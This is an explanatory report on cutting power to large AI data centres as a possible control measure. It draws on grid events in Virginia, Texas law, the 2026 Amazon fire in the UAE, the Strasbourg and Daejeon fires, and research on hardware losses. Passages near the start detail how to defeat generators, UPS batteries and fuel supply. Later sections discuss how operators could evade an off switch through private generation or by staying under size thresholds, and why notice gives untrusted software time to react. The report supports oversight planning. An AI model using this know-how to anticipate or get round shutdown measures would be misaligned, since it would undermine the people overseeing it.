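Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a facility that loses grid power "keeps computing without dropping a transaction" thanks to its UPS and generators.

To stop the computers, someone would also have to shut down the generators, as firefighters did at an Amazon data centre in the Emirates in 2026. The computers would then run on the UPS batteries until someone disconnected the UPS outputs or the batteries ran down. It is best to disable the generators before cutting the grid supply, so that they never start.

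Blocking fuel deliveries is another option, and it works much better against a large campus than a single hall. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a hall drawing 10 MW, including cooling, would use 2,700 litres an hour. One 30,000-litre tanker would supply it for 11 hours. A 1 GW campus would need nine tankers an hour. Either could run on stored fuel first, possibly for a day or more.

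A site with gas turbines gets its fuel by pipeline, so the gas supplier could cut off the fuel by closing a valve outside the site. But some turbines can switch to diesel, and the site may also have large batteries.

Opening the utility's breakers may not make the line safe to touch. During the 2026 fault, one data centre fed current back into the broken line three times. The current could have come from the site's own generators or from a second grid line connected through its switchgear. Either source would have endangered a repair crew that relied on the utility's breakers.

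### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reviewed the 2024 event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a permanent short circuit.

Many faults on overhead lines are brief, so breakers often close again automatically in case the fault has gone. The controls on this line made three attempts at each end, the first simultaneous and the rest staggered. Each attempt recreated the short circuit, so there were six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and nearby voltages fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

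The data centres disconnected themselves, and the utility's equipment worked correctly. The lost load was spread across about 60 connection points, according to Mughees and colleagues.

How long a site stayed off the grid depended on its backup system. A battery UPS normally returns its load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a rotary UPS, in which a flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand.

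Most of the lasting loss came from a third arrangement, in which the site counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, the site typically switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it to the grid. This protects it from a supply that keeps failing. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW, or 84 per cent of the total loss, then left the grid and did not return for hours.

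The grid's frequency rose only slightly, from the normal 60 hertz (Hz) to 60.047 Hz, and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage on heavily loaded lines.

Reconnection caused no significant problems either, but NERC warned that it might in future. If a large block of load returns suddenly, generators have to raise their output to match it. NERC therefore wants grid operators to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect.

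A utility watching only its own meters would have seen 1,260 MW of load disappear for hours, although that load had moved to backup power. The meters on the racks' own circuits are the ones to check after a deliberate power cut, because they show whether the racks are still drawing power.

### The larger event of July 2026

Two years later, a wire pulled loose on another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia and set off a similar chain of events.

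| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | 1,260 MW stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

The 2026 loss was about 22 per cent of the load in Dominion's area, and it came in two waves. The first wave of 2,970 MW raised the voltage, and 67 seconds later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, slightly more than the overall loss of 3,800 MW, perhaps because some load had already returned.

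According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres should not have disconnected for a fault that the grid had cleared normally. Site operators have little reason to agree, because switching to batteries costs them almost nothing and protects against losing a rack, which can be very expensive.

### Coordinating the disconnection of a gigawatt campus

Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. If 1 GW of demand disappears, their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises until they reduce their output. The two Virginia events raised the frequency by about 0.031 and 0.024 Hz per gigawatt. Based on those events, disconnecting a 1 GW campus would raise it by less than 0.05 Hz, which the eastern grid could probably handle without advance warning.

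Local voltage is a bigger concern. The second wave in 2026 shows that losing some data centres can cause others to disconnect from the grid. Cutting off one campus could therefore cause neighbouring data centres to switch to backup power, and any whose backup failed would lose power.

The same cut would matter more in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid. Its record demand is 85,508 MW, less than PJM was supplying on the morning of the 2026 event. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT counted 28 events between the start of 2023 and mid-2026 in which large computing sites dropped at least 100 MW of load because of voltage or frequency disturbances.

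Reliability rules limit how long an imbalance may last. In July 2026, PJM had 30 minutes to bring its imbalance back within the permitted range and did so in nine. How many megawatts of load a grid can safely lose at once depends on where the load is and which power plants are running, so planners have to work out the figure for each area.

With half an hour's notice, the grid operator could reduce generation by 33 MW a minute while the campus shut down three or four halls a minute. That is the safest approach for the grid, but it gives untrusted software up to half an hour to react. In an emergency, a reasonable compromise would be to call the grid operator just before the cut, so that its staff are ready to lower generation and disconnect capacitor banks. The same call would be worth making before pressing every EPO button on the campus, because the grid would lose just as much load.

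### NERC's 2026 alert

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about large computing loads. It was the third in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Through an earlier, lower-level alert, NERC had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads.

The new alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "essential actions":

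1. Collect detailed data on each site, including its UPS settings and on-site generation, and use them in computer models.
2. Study which faults could cause a dangerous loss of computing load, and tell grid operators how many megawatts are at stake.
3. Review a site again when it grows or changes its equipment or purpose.
4. Test each site before it enters service, where possible at full load and with the voltage 10 per cent above and below normal.
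5. Fix problems on the grid side that would make sites disconnect during ordinary faults, and work with customers on their own equipment.
6. Install fault recorders.
7. Set up direct communication with the sites, and use it to give instructions that prevent emergencies.

Despite their name, the actions are voluntary. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress on the actions by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking them. The alert places no obligations on data centres.

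In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for computing loads by 31 December. These won't require sites to tolerate a minimum level of voltage disturbance, a requirement Wharton expects in 2027. The August draft would require owners and operators to register sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above. The hypothetical hall would be too small on its own, but the 1 GW campus would have to register.

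The seventh action is the most useful for a deliberate shutdown, because it would give the grid operator and the site a working line of communication before they need one. The fourth, which includes testing breakers and remote-control signals, would also help because the utility would know that it can disconnect the site.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has gone further than NERC by writing curtailment, an ordered reduction in demand, into law. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the new law could prevent a repeat.

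Senate Bill 6 took effect in June 2025. The text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) contains four separate ways to reduce the demand of large customers:

| Provision | Who it covers | What it allows | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generation | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup generators can supply at least half their demand | ERCOT can have the utility order the site to run its generators or reduce load | "Reasonable notice", with no fixed time |
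| Co-location | New large customers drawing power directly from a plant that already existed on 1 September 2025 | The regulator can make the customer reduce load during certain events | 30 minutes to comply at the first two approved sites |
| Firm load shed | Most customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 | The utility can curtail the customer during ordered blackouts | No fixed time, but the utility must consult the customer where feasible |
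| Paid reductions | Customers of at least 75 MW that volunteer | ERCOT can call on them before an expected emergency | At least 24 hours |

ERCOT can use the backup-generation provision only after it has deployed nearly all the other services it buys to balance the grid. The customer can then either run its generators or reduce its load. An AI company would presumably run its generators and keep computing.

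The regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, reviews each co-location arrangement. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal, and the commission has another 60 to decide. The commission's rule repeats this timetable, according to the Texas Register. By June 2026 the commission had approved a 265 MW data centre beside a wind farm and a 760 MW one beside a gas plant, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). At both, ERCOT first sends a warning and then, if necessary, an instruction. The data centre has 30 minutes to cut its load or switch to backup, and the power plant must return its full output to the grid in the same time. ERCOT sends a third message to say when they can resume.

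The provision on firm load shed comes closest to a physical switch. Firm load shed means cutting off paying customers because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Utilities must have a protocol for curtailing each new customer the provision covers, and must install any equipment the protocol requires before connecting that customer. The statute sets no minimum size for these customers, and the law firm Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* describes the provision as covering all new non-critical customers at transmission voltage. Certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities are exempt. Utility Dive, however, describes the provision as applying to loads of 75 MW or more.

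The commission adopted its wider connection rules for large customers in September 2026, after dropping a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) shows that in September ERCOT was also drafting the detailed procedures for ordering co-located sites and sites with backup generators to curtail.

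The law permits an order because of an electricity shortage, not because an AI system is dangerous. Lawmakers wanted to manage fast-growing demand "to prevent reliability risks", according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). A data centre can comply by switching to its own generators, even if every GPU is still running. Press reports that call the law an AI "kill switch" are therefore misleading. So is GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025), which wrote of "emergency cutoffs" and of shutting data centres down so that homes and hospitals can keep running.

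### Energy infrastructure as an AI safety measure

Some people concerned with AI safety think the electricity system could still help control AI. People can copy a model in minutes and smuggle chips across borders, but they can't easily hide or move a gigawatt campus. Such a campus needs land, transformers and a grid connection, and each usually requires someone's permission. Governments could use those permissions to find out who runs the largest sites and what they use them for, and to require a tested way to shut a site down before it receives power.

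Supporters want grid disconnection to be available alongside chip controls and model testing. They argue that it would fail for different reasons, so it could still work when the other two don't. For example, a company might hide a dangerous model from safety testers but would still need hundreds of megawatts to run it at scale.

Some of what a government would need to find large AI training sites and cut their power already exists. Hydro-Québec, the utility in the Canadian province of Quebec, has separate conditions for customers who mine cryptocurrency, so there is precedent for asking what computers are used for. In its alert, NERC tells grid planners to ask whether a site will do AI training, inference or something else. The answer helps planners predict how the load will behave, but it could also help a government locate the largest training sites. Texas already requires curtailment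 equipment as a condition of connection.

Private generation is the main weakness of this idea, because a site that makes all its own electricity has no grid connection to refuse or cut. In Texas, sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may have to register with the commission, according to Utility Dive. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) points out that even a grid-connected site can avoid the co-location provision by building a new power plant instead of using an existing one. Stricter conditions on grid power would give companies another reason to generate their own.

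This objection is strong against using the grid breaker as an off switch but weaker against using the energy system to see what companies are building. Gas turbines are large, need fuel and usually require environmental permits, so a private power plant for a gigawatt campus would be hard to hide.

Companies could also stay below the size thresholds. Six of the hypothetical halls would hold 27,648 GPUs and draw at most about 70 MW, including support equipment and cooling, which is just under the 75 MW threshold in Texas. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 older GPUs, according to Mughees and colleagues. A threshold meant for AI safety would therefore have to be lower than one meant to protect the grid, or be set by the number of GPUs.

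Regulators could cover sites that generate their own power by applying the shutdown requirement to the building instead of its grid connection. For example, they could require any large AI site to have a tested disconnect that also stops its generators and isolates its batteries.

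## Power cut by firefighters: Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in 2026

On 1 March 2026, firefighters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) shut off both the grid supply and the generators at a burning Amazon data centre. This is the closest documented case to outsiders switching off an entire modern cloud site. The firefighters cut the power so they could fight the fire safely, and stopping the computers was a side effect. Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore power.

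### 1 March, hour by hour

Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions. Each region contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres isolated from the other zones (Profit, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities*, 2026). The UAE region had three zones. The one that caught fire, mec1-az2, was in Dubai, according to The Stack.

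This timeline comes from the public status log of AWS (2026). Times are local, 12 hours ahead of the US Pacific time in Amazon's messages.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:30 p.m. | Objects strike the data centre, causing sparks and a fire |
| 4:51 p.m. | Amazon reports that it is investigating problems in the region |
| 5:19 p.m. | It traces them to power and connectivity in one zone |
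| 6:09 p.m. | It confirms that computers and storage in the zone are unavailable |
| 7:09 p.m. | Most Amazon services have moved their traffic to the other zones |
| 8:59 p.m. | Extra demand in the other zones is delaying customers who want new machines there |
| 9:41 p.m. | Amazon discloses the strike, the fire and the firefighters' power cut, and says it is waiting for permission to restore power |
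| 2:28 a.m. | It still expects restoration to take several hours |
| 4:26 a.m. | It stops giving an estimate |

Amazon put the strike at about 4:30 p.m., but in a message the next day it put the power cut at about 4 p.m., before the fire could have started. At least one of these times must be wrong or very approximate, so they don't show how quickly the firefighters cut the power. The strike may also have stopped some of the computers before the firefighters cut the power, because Amazon later wrote that the drone strikes had disrupted power to its equipment.

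Amazon hasn't said who operated the switches, whether its own staff helped, or what happened to the UPS batteries. In the hypothetical hall, the batteries would have kept the computers running for about five more minutes.

Amazon did not mention the need for permission until more than five hours after the strike. It never announced on the status page that permission had been granted or that this zone had power again.

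### The second zone and the drone strikes

On the morning of 2 March, about 18 hours after the first strike, Amazon began investigating new problems in Bahrain, which has its own Amazon region, and then in the UAE within three minutes. At 10:46 a.m., Amazon confirmed that another UAE zone, mec1-az3, had a power failure.

Firefighters may not have caused this second failure. *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026), a Reuters report published in The News, says the authorities cut power to two clusters of data centres, and cites Amazon's status page. But Amazon mentioned the fire department only when describing the first zone. It called the second failure a "localized power issue", which could mean damage from the strike. The power cut in the first zone is therefore the only one well documented as the work of firefighters.

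Early on 3 March, Amazon acknowledged for the first time that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE sites (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli attacks. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

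### What failed after one zone, and after two

Losing the first zone did limited harm to the rest of the region. Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working normally because Amazon had designed it to survive the loss of any one zone. Amazon said that customers who ran copies of their applications in several zones were unaffected.

The zones were not completely independent, however. Customers elsewhere in the region had trouble assigning network addresses to their machines, and some requests for network information failed unless the customer named the exact machine. It took Amazon until about 6 a.m. the next day to fix the address problem and let customers move addresses from the zone that had lost power to a working one.

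The second failure was much worse. S3 often failed to save or return data. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone generally stayed up. The web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their machines also had problems, while Amazon was advising them to move elsewhere.

404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* counted about 60 affected services. Amazon's list eventually grew to more than 130, including Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers, and SageMaker, which customers use to build and train their own models.

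Many of the customer failures that reached the press came on 2 and 3 March, with two zones down:

- Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre stopped working, and the bank sent customers with urgent business to its branches. Emirates NBD had delays in phone and WhatsApp banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent problems online, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026).
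- The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay had outages, as did Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app.
- EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* adds the investment platform Sarwa, and Digital Today adds the software company Snowflake.

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" without naming Amazon, so the link in its case is likely but unconfirmed.

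The failure also affected customers of companies that sell software running on Amazon's computers. Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) shows problems with one of its services from the first evening, when only one zone was down. Two days later, most of the Amazon services it relied on were still offline. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, lost its UAE region completely. On 19 March it was still directing customers to its advice on moving elsewhere, according to its *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026).

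If its operator had spread it across zones, an AI model that customers use through a cloud service would probably keep running after a power cut at one site, like S3. Within about two and a half hours of the Dubai strike, most Amazon services had moved their traffic to the other zones.

### The power cut and the physical damage

A power cut alone usually ends within hours after staff are allowed to switch the supply back on, as in California and New York. Amazon seemed to expect a similar recovery on the first evening, when it planned to restore power and connectivity over several hours once it had permission.

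On the evening of 2 March, Amazon said it now expected recovery to take at least a day, because it had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with the authorities, and make sure its staff would be safe. About ten hours later it added that firefighting had caused water damage at some sites. By 30 April it expected a return to normal operation to take "several months".

On 15 September, more than six months after the strike, Amazon gave up on restoring access to anything that existed only in mec1-az2. It was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, including mec1-az1, which had been working normally in early March.

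Amazon's Bahrain region fared even worse. Amazon wrote that the region became unavailable in April, after it lost a second zone. Two of Amazon's customers noticed problems earlier. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) reported problems in a second Bahrain zone on 24 March, and Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reported rising errors the night before. As of 2 April, Kong could not give its customers a restoration date. In September, Amazon also gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain.

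Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that Amazon cannot restart one UAE site and several in Bahrain. Amazon itself made the narrower claim that it could not restore access to data and resources, and said it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE.

The firefighters' power cut can explain the first few hours of downtime at mec1-az2, any unsaved work lost when the machines stopped, and the wait for permission. It can't plausibly explain months of repairs or the permanent loss of a zone's data, which impact, fire and water explain much better. The cut may even have saved some equipment, because a circuit board that gets wet while live can short-circuit, but one that is off might survive once it dries.

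### Why firefighters want the power off

A firefighter can get a shock by touching a damaged cable, cutting into a wall, or stepping into water that has reached live equipment. Current can also travel back along a jet of water to the person holding the hose. A wide spray is safer than a solid jet because it breaks into separate drops, but it doesn't reach as far. Smoke makes these hazards harder to avoid because crews often have to find their way by touch.

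A live electrical fault can also restart a fire that crews have put out. Until someone confirms the power is off, a commander may keep crews out of the room or limit them to extinguishers that don't use water.

Opening a UPS's breakers disconnects the racks, but the battery cells stay charged. Large UPS units connect those cells in strings of several hundred volts, which is enough to kill. Letting the batteries run down doesn't remove the danger, because a UPS stops drawing on them before they are empty.

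Lithium-ion batteries, which many newer data centres use, pose another hazard, called thermal runaway. A damaged or overheated cell can start a chemical reaction that generates its own heat and spreads to neighbouring cells, even without outside current. Firefighters use large amounts of water to cool the cells and stop the spread, but the water can also short-circuit batteries that the fire hasn't reached.

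### Checking that the power is off

In most buildings, a fire crew can ask the utility to cut the supply and be fairly confident that nothing inside is still live, although rooftop solar panels are making this less reliable. A data centre, however, has generators and batteries designed to keep its equipment powered when the utility supply is lost.

A running generator is easy to hear, but on a large campus it may be hard to tell which building it supplies. A UPS running on batteries may be little louder than the fans around it. The racks may still have power in a dark hall, because the lights may be on a different circuit. A control-room screen that shows every breaker open may be wrong, because its sensors and cables may have burned.

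To prove that the power is off, a qualified electrician usually tests the equipment for voltage and then padlocks the breakers open. This is awkward during a fire, because the electrician may have to enter the room that the crew wants to check. Many of the hand-held detectors that fire crews carry respond only to alternating current, so they would not detect a live battery string, the 50-volt bar inside an AI rack, or the 800-volt direct-current supply that NVIDIA plans for future halls. A display at the building's entrance would help a great deal if it showed whether each hall still has voltage on both the alternating-current and direct-current sides.

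Anyone cutting power to stop an AI system would face the same uncertainty, but they would worry about a rack that is still computing rather than a circuit that could kill someone.

### Strasbourg, 2021

The French cloud company OVHcloud lost its SBG2 data centre in Strasbourg to a fire that began in a power room on the night of 10 March 2021. France's industrial accident investigator, BEA-RI, did not settle on a cause, but it found high moisture readings near an inverter in the hour before the fire, according to DatacenterDynamics.

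Firefighters arrived quickly but could not save SBG2 or stop the fire from reaching neighbouring buildings. BEA-RI attributed this to the building's design, the lack of automatic extinguishers, the limited water supply in the area, and the time it took to make the site electrically safe.

The local fire service also investigated. According to a summary of its findings on NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, the delay occurred because the site had no general cut-off switch and the local electricity company's crew, who arrived at 1:20 a.m., had difficulty cutting the power. The isolation took about three hours in all. An EPO button in the hypothetical hall would take about a tenth of a second, but it would cut power only to that hall, not the incoming supply or the generators.

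The Strasbourg case suggests that an outside crew can't be expected to work out a data centre's power system during an emergency, because even the company that supplied the electricity struggled. A single marked control and a drill would have helped. BEA-RI recommended that operators draw up emergency plans with the fire service that include how to cut the power.

Isolating the site also affected buildings that were not on fire. Two of OVHcloud's four data centres there escaped fire damage but stayed off for days. Smoke from unconnected batteries in one of the older buildings then set back the restart on 19 March.

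### Daejeon, 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, lithium-ion UPS batteries caught fire in Daejeon, South Korea, at the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for much of the country's government. Workers were preparing to move the batteries out of a fifth-floor room near the servers to reduce the risk from a battery fire.

Police later concluded that the workers had begun disconnecting the batteries without first switching off all the battery racks. Incomplete isolation was therefore a cause of this fire, whereas in Strasbourg slow isolation helped a fire spread. Cutting the power could not have stopped the cells once they were burning. The fire lasted about 22 hours and burned 384 battery packs. Firefighters hesitated to flood the room because they wanted to protect the servers, and afterwards they put batteries in tanks of water to keep them from reigniting.

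The government at first counted 647 systems offline, and later raised the total to 709. They included online services for identity documents, post and banking, and civil complaints. Only 96 of the original 647 were in the area that burned. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution because the cooling had failed and the equipment could have overheated.

The undamaged systems were easier to recover, and some returned within three days. The last of the 709 came back in late December, about three months after the fire. The government never recovered 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which were on a storage system with no backup at another site. As in the UAE, operators could reverse the shutdown but could not recover data whose only copy had been destroyed.

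### Who may cut the power, and who may restore it

A fire commander generally doesn't need the owner's consent to cut the power. In England and Wales, the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets authorised firefighters do anything they reasonably believe necessary to put out a fire or to protect life and property. They may enter by force, and obstructing them without a reasonable excuse is a crime.

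The International Fire Code, a model code that many US states and cities adopt, lets the fire official authorise disconnecting a building's utilities so that crews can work safely. The official must notify the utility and, where possible, the owner, but the owner has no veto. In France, the mayor or prefect directs the emergency response, and the fire service's commander can take urgent measures when danger is imminent.

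Amazon did not say what legal authority the firefighters in Dubai acted under, and gave no sign that it had objected. It had little reason to object, since its building was on fire and its staff were at risk.

These powers are broad, but they depend on a fire or a similar emergency, so a fire commander could not use them to shut down a hall just because an AI system was behaving dangerously. Government orders aimed at AI would need a different legal basis. The powers also tend to cover only the actions the commander needs to take for the operation. A commander could therefore justify cutting power to a burning hall much more easily than to an undamaged one a kilometre away, even if both run the same model.

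Restoring power usually takes more than one decision. The fire commander first has to release the building. Police or safety investigators may then keep part of it closed to preserve evidence. The utility may refuse to reconnect the supply until an electrician or inspector has certified that the wiring is safe. After that, the owner decides when to start the computers. Amazon wrote that it was waiting for permission, which is the first of these stages, and its later references to local authorities suggest that others followed.

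The main difference from the EPO cases is that Amazon wanted the power back in Dubai but someone else controlled the site. In California and New York, the staff also wanted the power back, and could restore it themselves as soon as they understood what had happened. Firefighters can therefore keep a data centre shut down against its owner's wishes, without padlocking every breaker, for as long as the authorities consider the building unsafe. Once the authorities release it, they can no longer use fire powers to keep the computers off.

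## What a sudden power cut does to hardware and running jobs

A sudden power cut can cause four kinds of loss. Jobs lose the work they have done since their last checkpoint. Stored data can become corrupted. Some parts fail when the power returns or in the weeks after. If the coolant pumps stop along with the computers, the heat left in the racks might damage hardware. Nobody can tell from the Dubai case how much harm the power cut did by itself, because drones, fire and water also damaged the building.

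### Work since the last checkpoint

A training job that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes can lose up to 30 minutes of work. If the cut comes at a random moment, the average is 15 minutes. For the hypothetical hall, that means:

4,608 GPUs × 0.25 hours = 1,152 GPU-hours

At $3 per GPU-hour, as before, the lost work is worth about $3,500.

The real figure is slightly higher because a checkpoint takes time to write. If the power goes off during the write, the new copy is useless and the job has to go back to the previous one. When training continues during the write, the average loss is:

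number of GPUs × (T ÷ 2 + w)

Here T is the time between checkpoints and w is the time to write one. A two-minute write would raise the hall's average loss to about 1,306 GPU-hours, and saving every five minutes would then reduce it to about 346.

Downtime usually wastes more GPU-hours than the lost work does. A hall that takes four hours to restart loses 18,432 GPU-hours, or 16 times the 1,152 in the first example. If the hall is running models for users rather than training models, the cut ends the requests in progress, and users have to resend them.

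A sudden power cut also erases everything in the computers' memory. If the hall was shut down because of an AI system's behaviour, investigators would probably want to know which programs were running and what they were doing, but they would have only the logs that reached storage in time. Continuously copying logs to a machine outside the hall would preserve most of that record.

On an older IBM computer with built-in batteries, the owner can fit a cable that lets the room's emergency power-off (EPO) control disconnect the batteries too. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* warns that everything in memory is lost when the batteries are disconnected this way.

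### Corrupted data

Much of the laboratory evidence on storage is more than a decade old. Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault*, tested 15 solid-state drives from five manufacturers. They built a circuit that cut power to the drive at a random moment while a computer, which stayed on, wrote to random places on it. Each record carried a checksum (a number that reveals whether data has changed), a timestamp and its intended location, so the team could tell which records were missing, damaged or out of order.

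After more than 3,000 cuts, only two of the 15 drives had behaved correctly. Some of the others had more than one problem:

| Problem | Drives affected |
|---|---|
| Writes missing or out of order | 8 |
| Random errors in stored data | 3 |
| Blocks containing a mixture of old and new data | 3 |
| Almost a third of the drive inaccessible | 1 |
| Drive completely dead | 1 |

Three years later, the team found that a bug in Linux, rather than the drives, had caused many of the missing writes. The version used in the first tests had a fault in how it told drives to store data permanently. *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2016) reports that one drive had these errors after every power cut on the old version but after only 4 per cent of cuts on a corrected one. On the corrected version, three other drives no longer had the errors, while two still had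 them after about a third of cuts.

In the 2016 results, 14 of the 17 drives had at least one error. Five of the 17 had power-loss protection, such as a large capacitor that lets the drive finish its writes. Three of those five were the only solid-state drives without errors. Protection therefore seems to help a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that a drive will avoid errors. Many data-centre drives now have it, though there seems to be no comparable public test of drives sold in 2025 or 2026.

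A checkpoint completed several minutes before the cut is much safer than one in progress. In the 2016 analysis, every block that mixed old and new data came from the last record before the cut. The dead drive and the one that lost almost a third of its contents are more worrying because those failures also destroyed older data. These were two cases in about 3,300 cuts. At that rate, if 5,000 drives lost power together, about three would fail this badly. The real number is probably lower, since the tests were deliberately harsh. Storage systems that spread copies across many drives can usually survive a few failures.

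*On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (Zheng, Zhang and Dajani, 2025) concludes that overwriting the only copy of any data is unsafe. It also warns that databases and file systems often rely on drives completing writes in the right order, which some drives don't do when the power fails. For a training run, the sensible precaution is to write each new checkpoint alongside the previous one, verify its checksum before deleting the old one, and keep a recent copy outside the hall.

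### Parts that fail at or after restart

The best statistics on hardware come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013) analysed nine years of failure records from ten of the laboratory's computer clusters, about 2,900 machines in total. They compared how often machines failed in the day, week or month after a power problem with how often they failed in a random period of the same length.

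In the month after a power problem, hardware failures were five to ten times as likely as usual. After power outages, circuit boards and power supplies failed 16 to 20 times as often as usual, and memory five times as often. Processor failures did not clearly increase. About a quarter of affected machines needed unscheduled hardware maintenance within a month of an outage or a voltage spike, nearly 90 times the normal rate.

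In the week after a power outage, software failures were 45 times as likely as usual. Most of the software failures after power problems involved shared storage. El-Sayed and Schroeder suspected that the loss of power had left the storage in an inconsistent state.

These are correlations, and they probably overstate what a deliberate cut would do. An accidental outage may come with voltage spikes that do the damage, and opening a breaker on a healthy supply should not cause such spikes. Outages also tended to recur, so some machines may have failed because of a second one. A restart can reveal a part that was already failing, and staff look harder for faults after an outage. The clusters date from around 2000 and had no GPUs.

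The same records give little reason to cut the cooling instead of the power. Hardware failures were six to nine times as likely as usual after a chiller failure, and about 40 times as likely on the day after a fan failure.

Recent outages at GPU sites look less damaging. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, lost power at one data centre at 21:06 UTC on 14 February 2026. The cut restarted 246 GPU machines and affected the main network switches and storage. All the machines were back online by 01:23, according to Pingoru's *Lambda GPU Cloud incident* (2026). Storage problems lasted longer, as at Los Alamos, and Lambda told some customers to restart their virtual machines because their shared folders were still empty or out of date.

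A brief disturbance on the city's power lines shut down most of the computing clusters at FAU, a university in Erlangen, Germany, at about 4:30 p.m. on 26 November 2025. FAU's *Systems down due to power glitch* (2025) reports that the first GPU machines returned within two hours, but two large clusters stayed down until the next morning because the building's central cooling had also failed. A blown fuse turned off one group of machines again that evening, and one rack was still down three days after the disturbance.

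A power loss in April 2026 ended every running job at the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which several universities share, but staff expected the stored data to be safe, according to IsDown's *MGHPCC power loss* (2026). FAS Research Computing's *Power Loss at MGHPCC*, a notice about a power loss there after a cooling failure, reported that most machines were back in service and that Harvard staff would fix the rest over several days.

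None of these notices gives a failure rate for the following month, so they can't be compared directly with the Los Alamos figures. They also leave out how many machines were faulty beforehand. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), an analysis of errors on a US supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, found that each machine was available 99.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about six of the hypothetical hall's 1,152 compute trays would be out of service at any moment, even without a power cut.

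Repairing an electrical fault can take much longer than recovering from a power cut. In January 2025, a fault disabled a GPU rack in Betzy, a Norwegian supercomputer. The manufacturer's technicians had to check every component before anyone could switch the rack on again, and the machines returned to service on 20 March, according to Sigma2's *Electrical problems in Betzy GPU rack* (2025).

NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* tells administrators to cut AC power to a whole GB200 rack after firmware upgrades and some repairs, so losing that supply is routine for the hardware. But another version of the document tells them to halt the compute trays and switches in software first. Neither version shows that a cut under full load is harmless.

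SambaNova, which makes a different type of AI computer, is more cautious. Its *DataScale SN30 power management* tells customers to shut the equipment down in the correct order to avoid damage, and its *Foundation Services Rack power management* warns that switching components off during a firmware update might damage them. An interrupted update can leave a device without working start-up software, even if nothing has burned out. Operators can limit this risk by updating only a few racks at a time.

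### Heat left in the racks

Chips can start to overheat in less than half a minute if they stay powered after the cooling pumps stop. If their power goes off at the same moment as the pumps, they receive only the energy left in the rack's capacitors.

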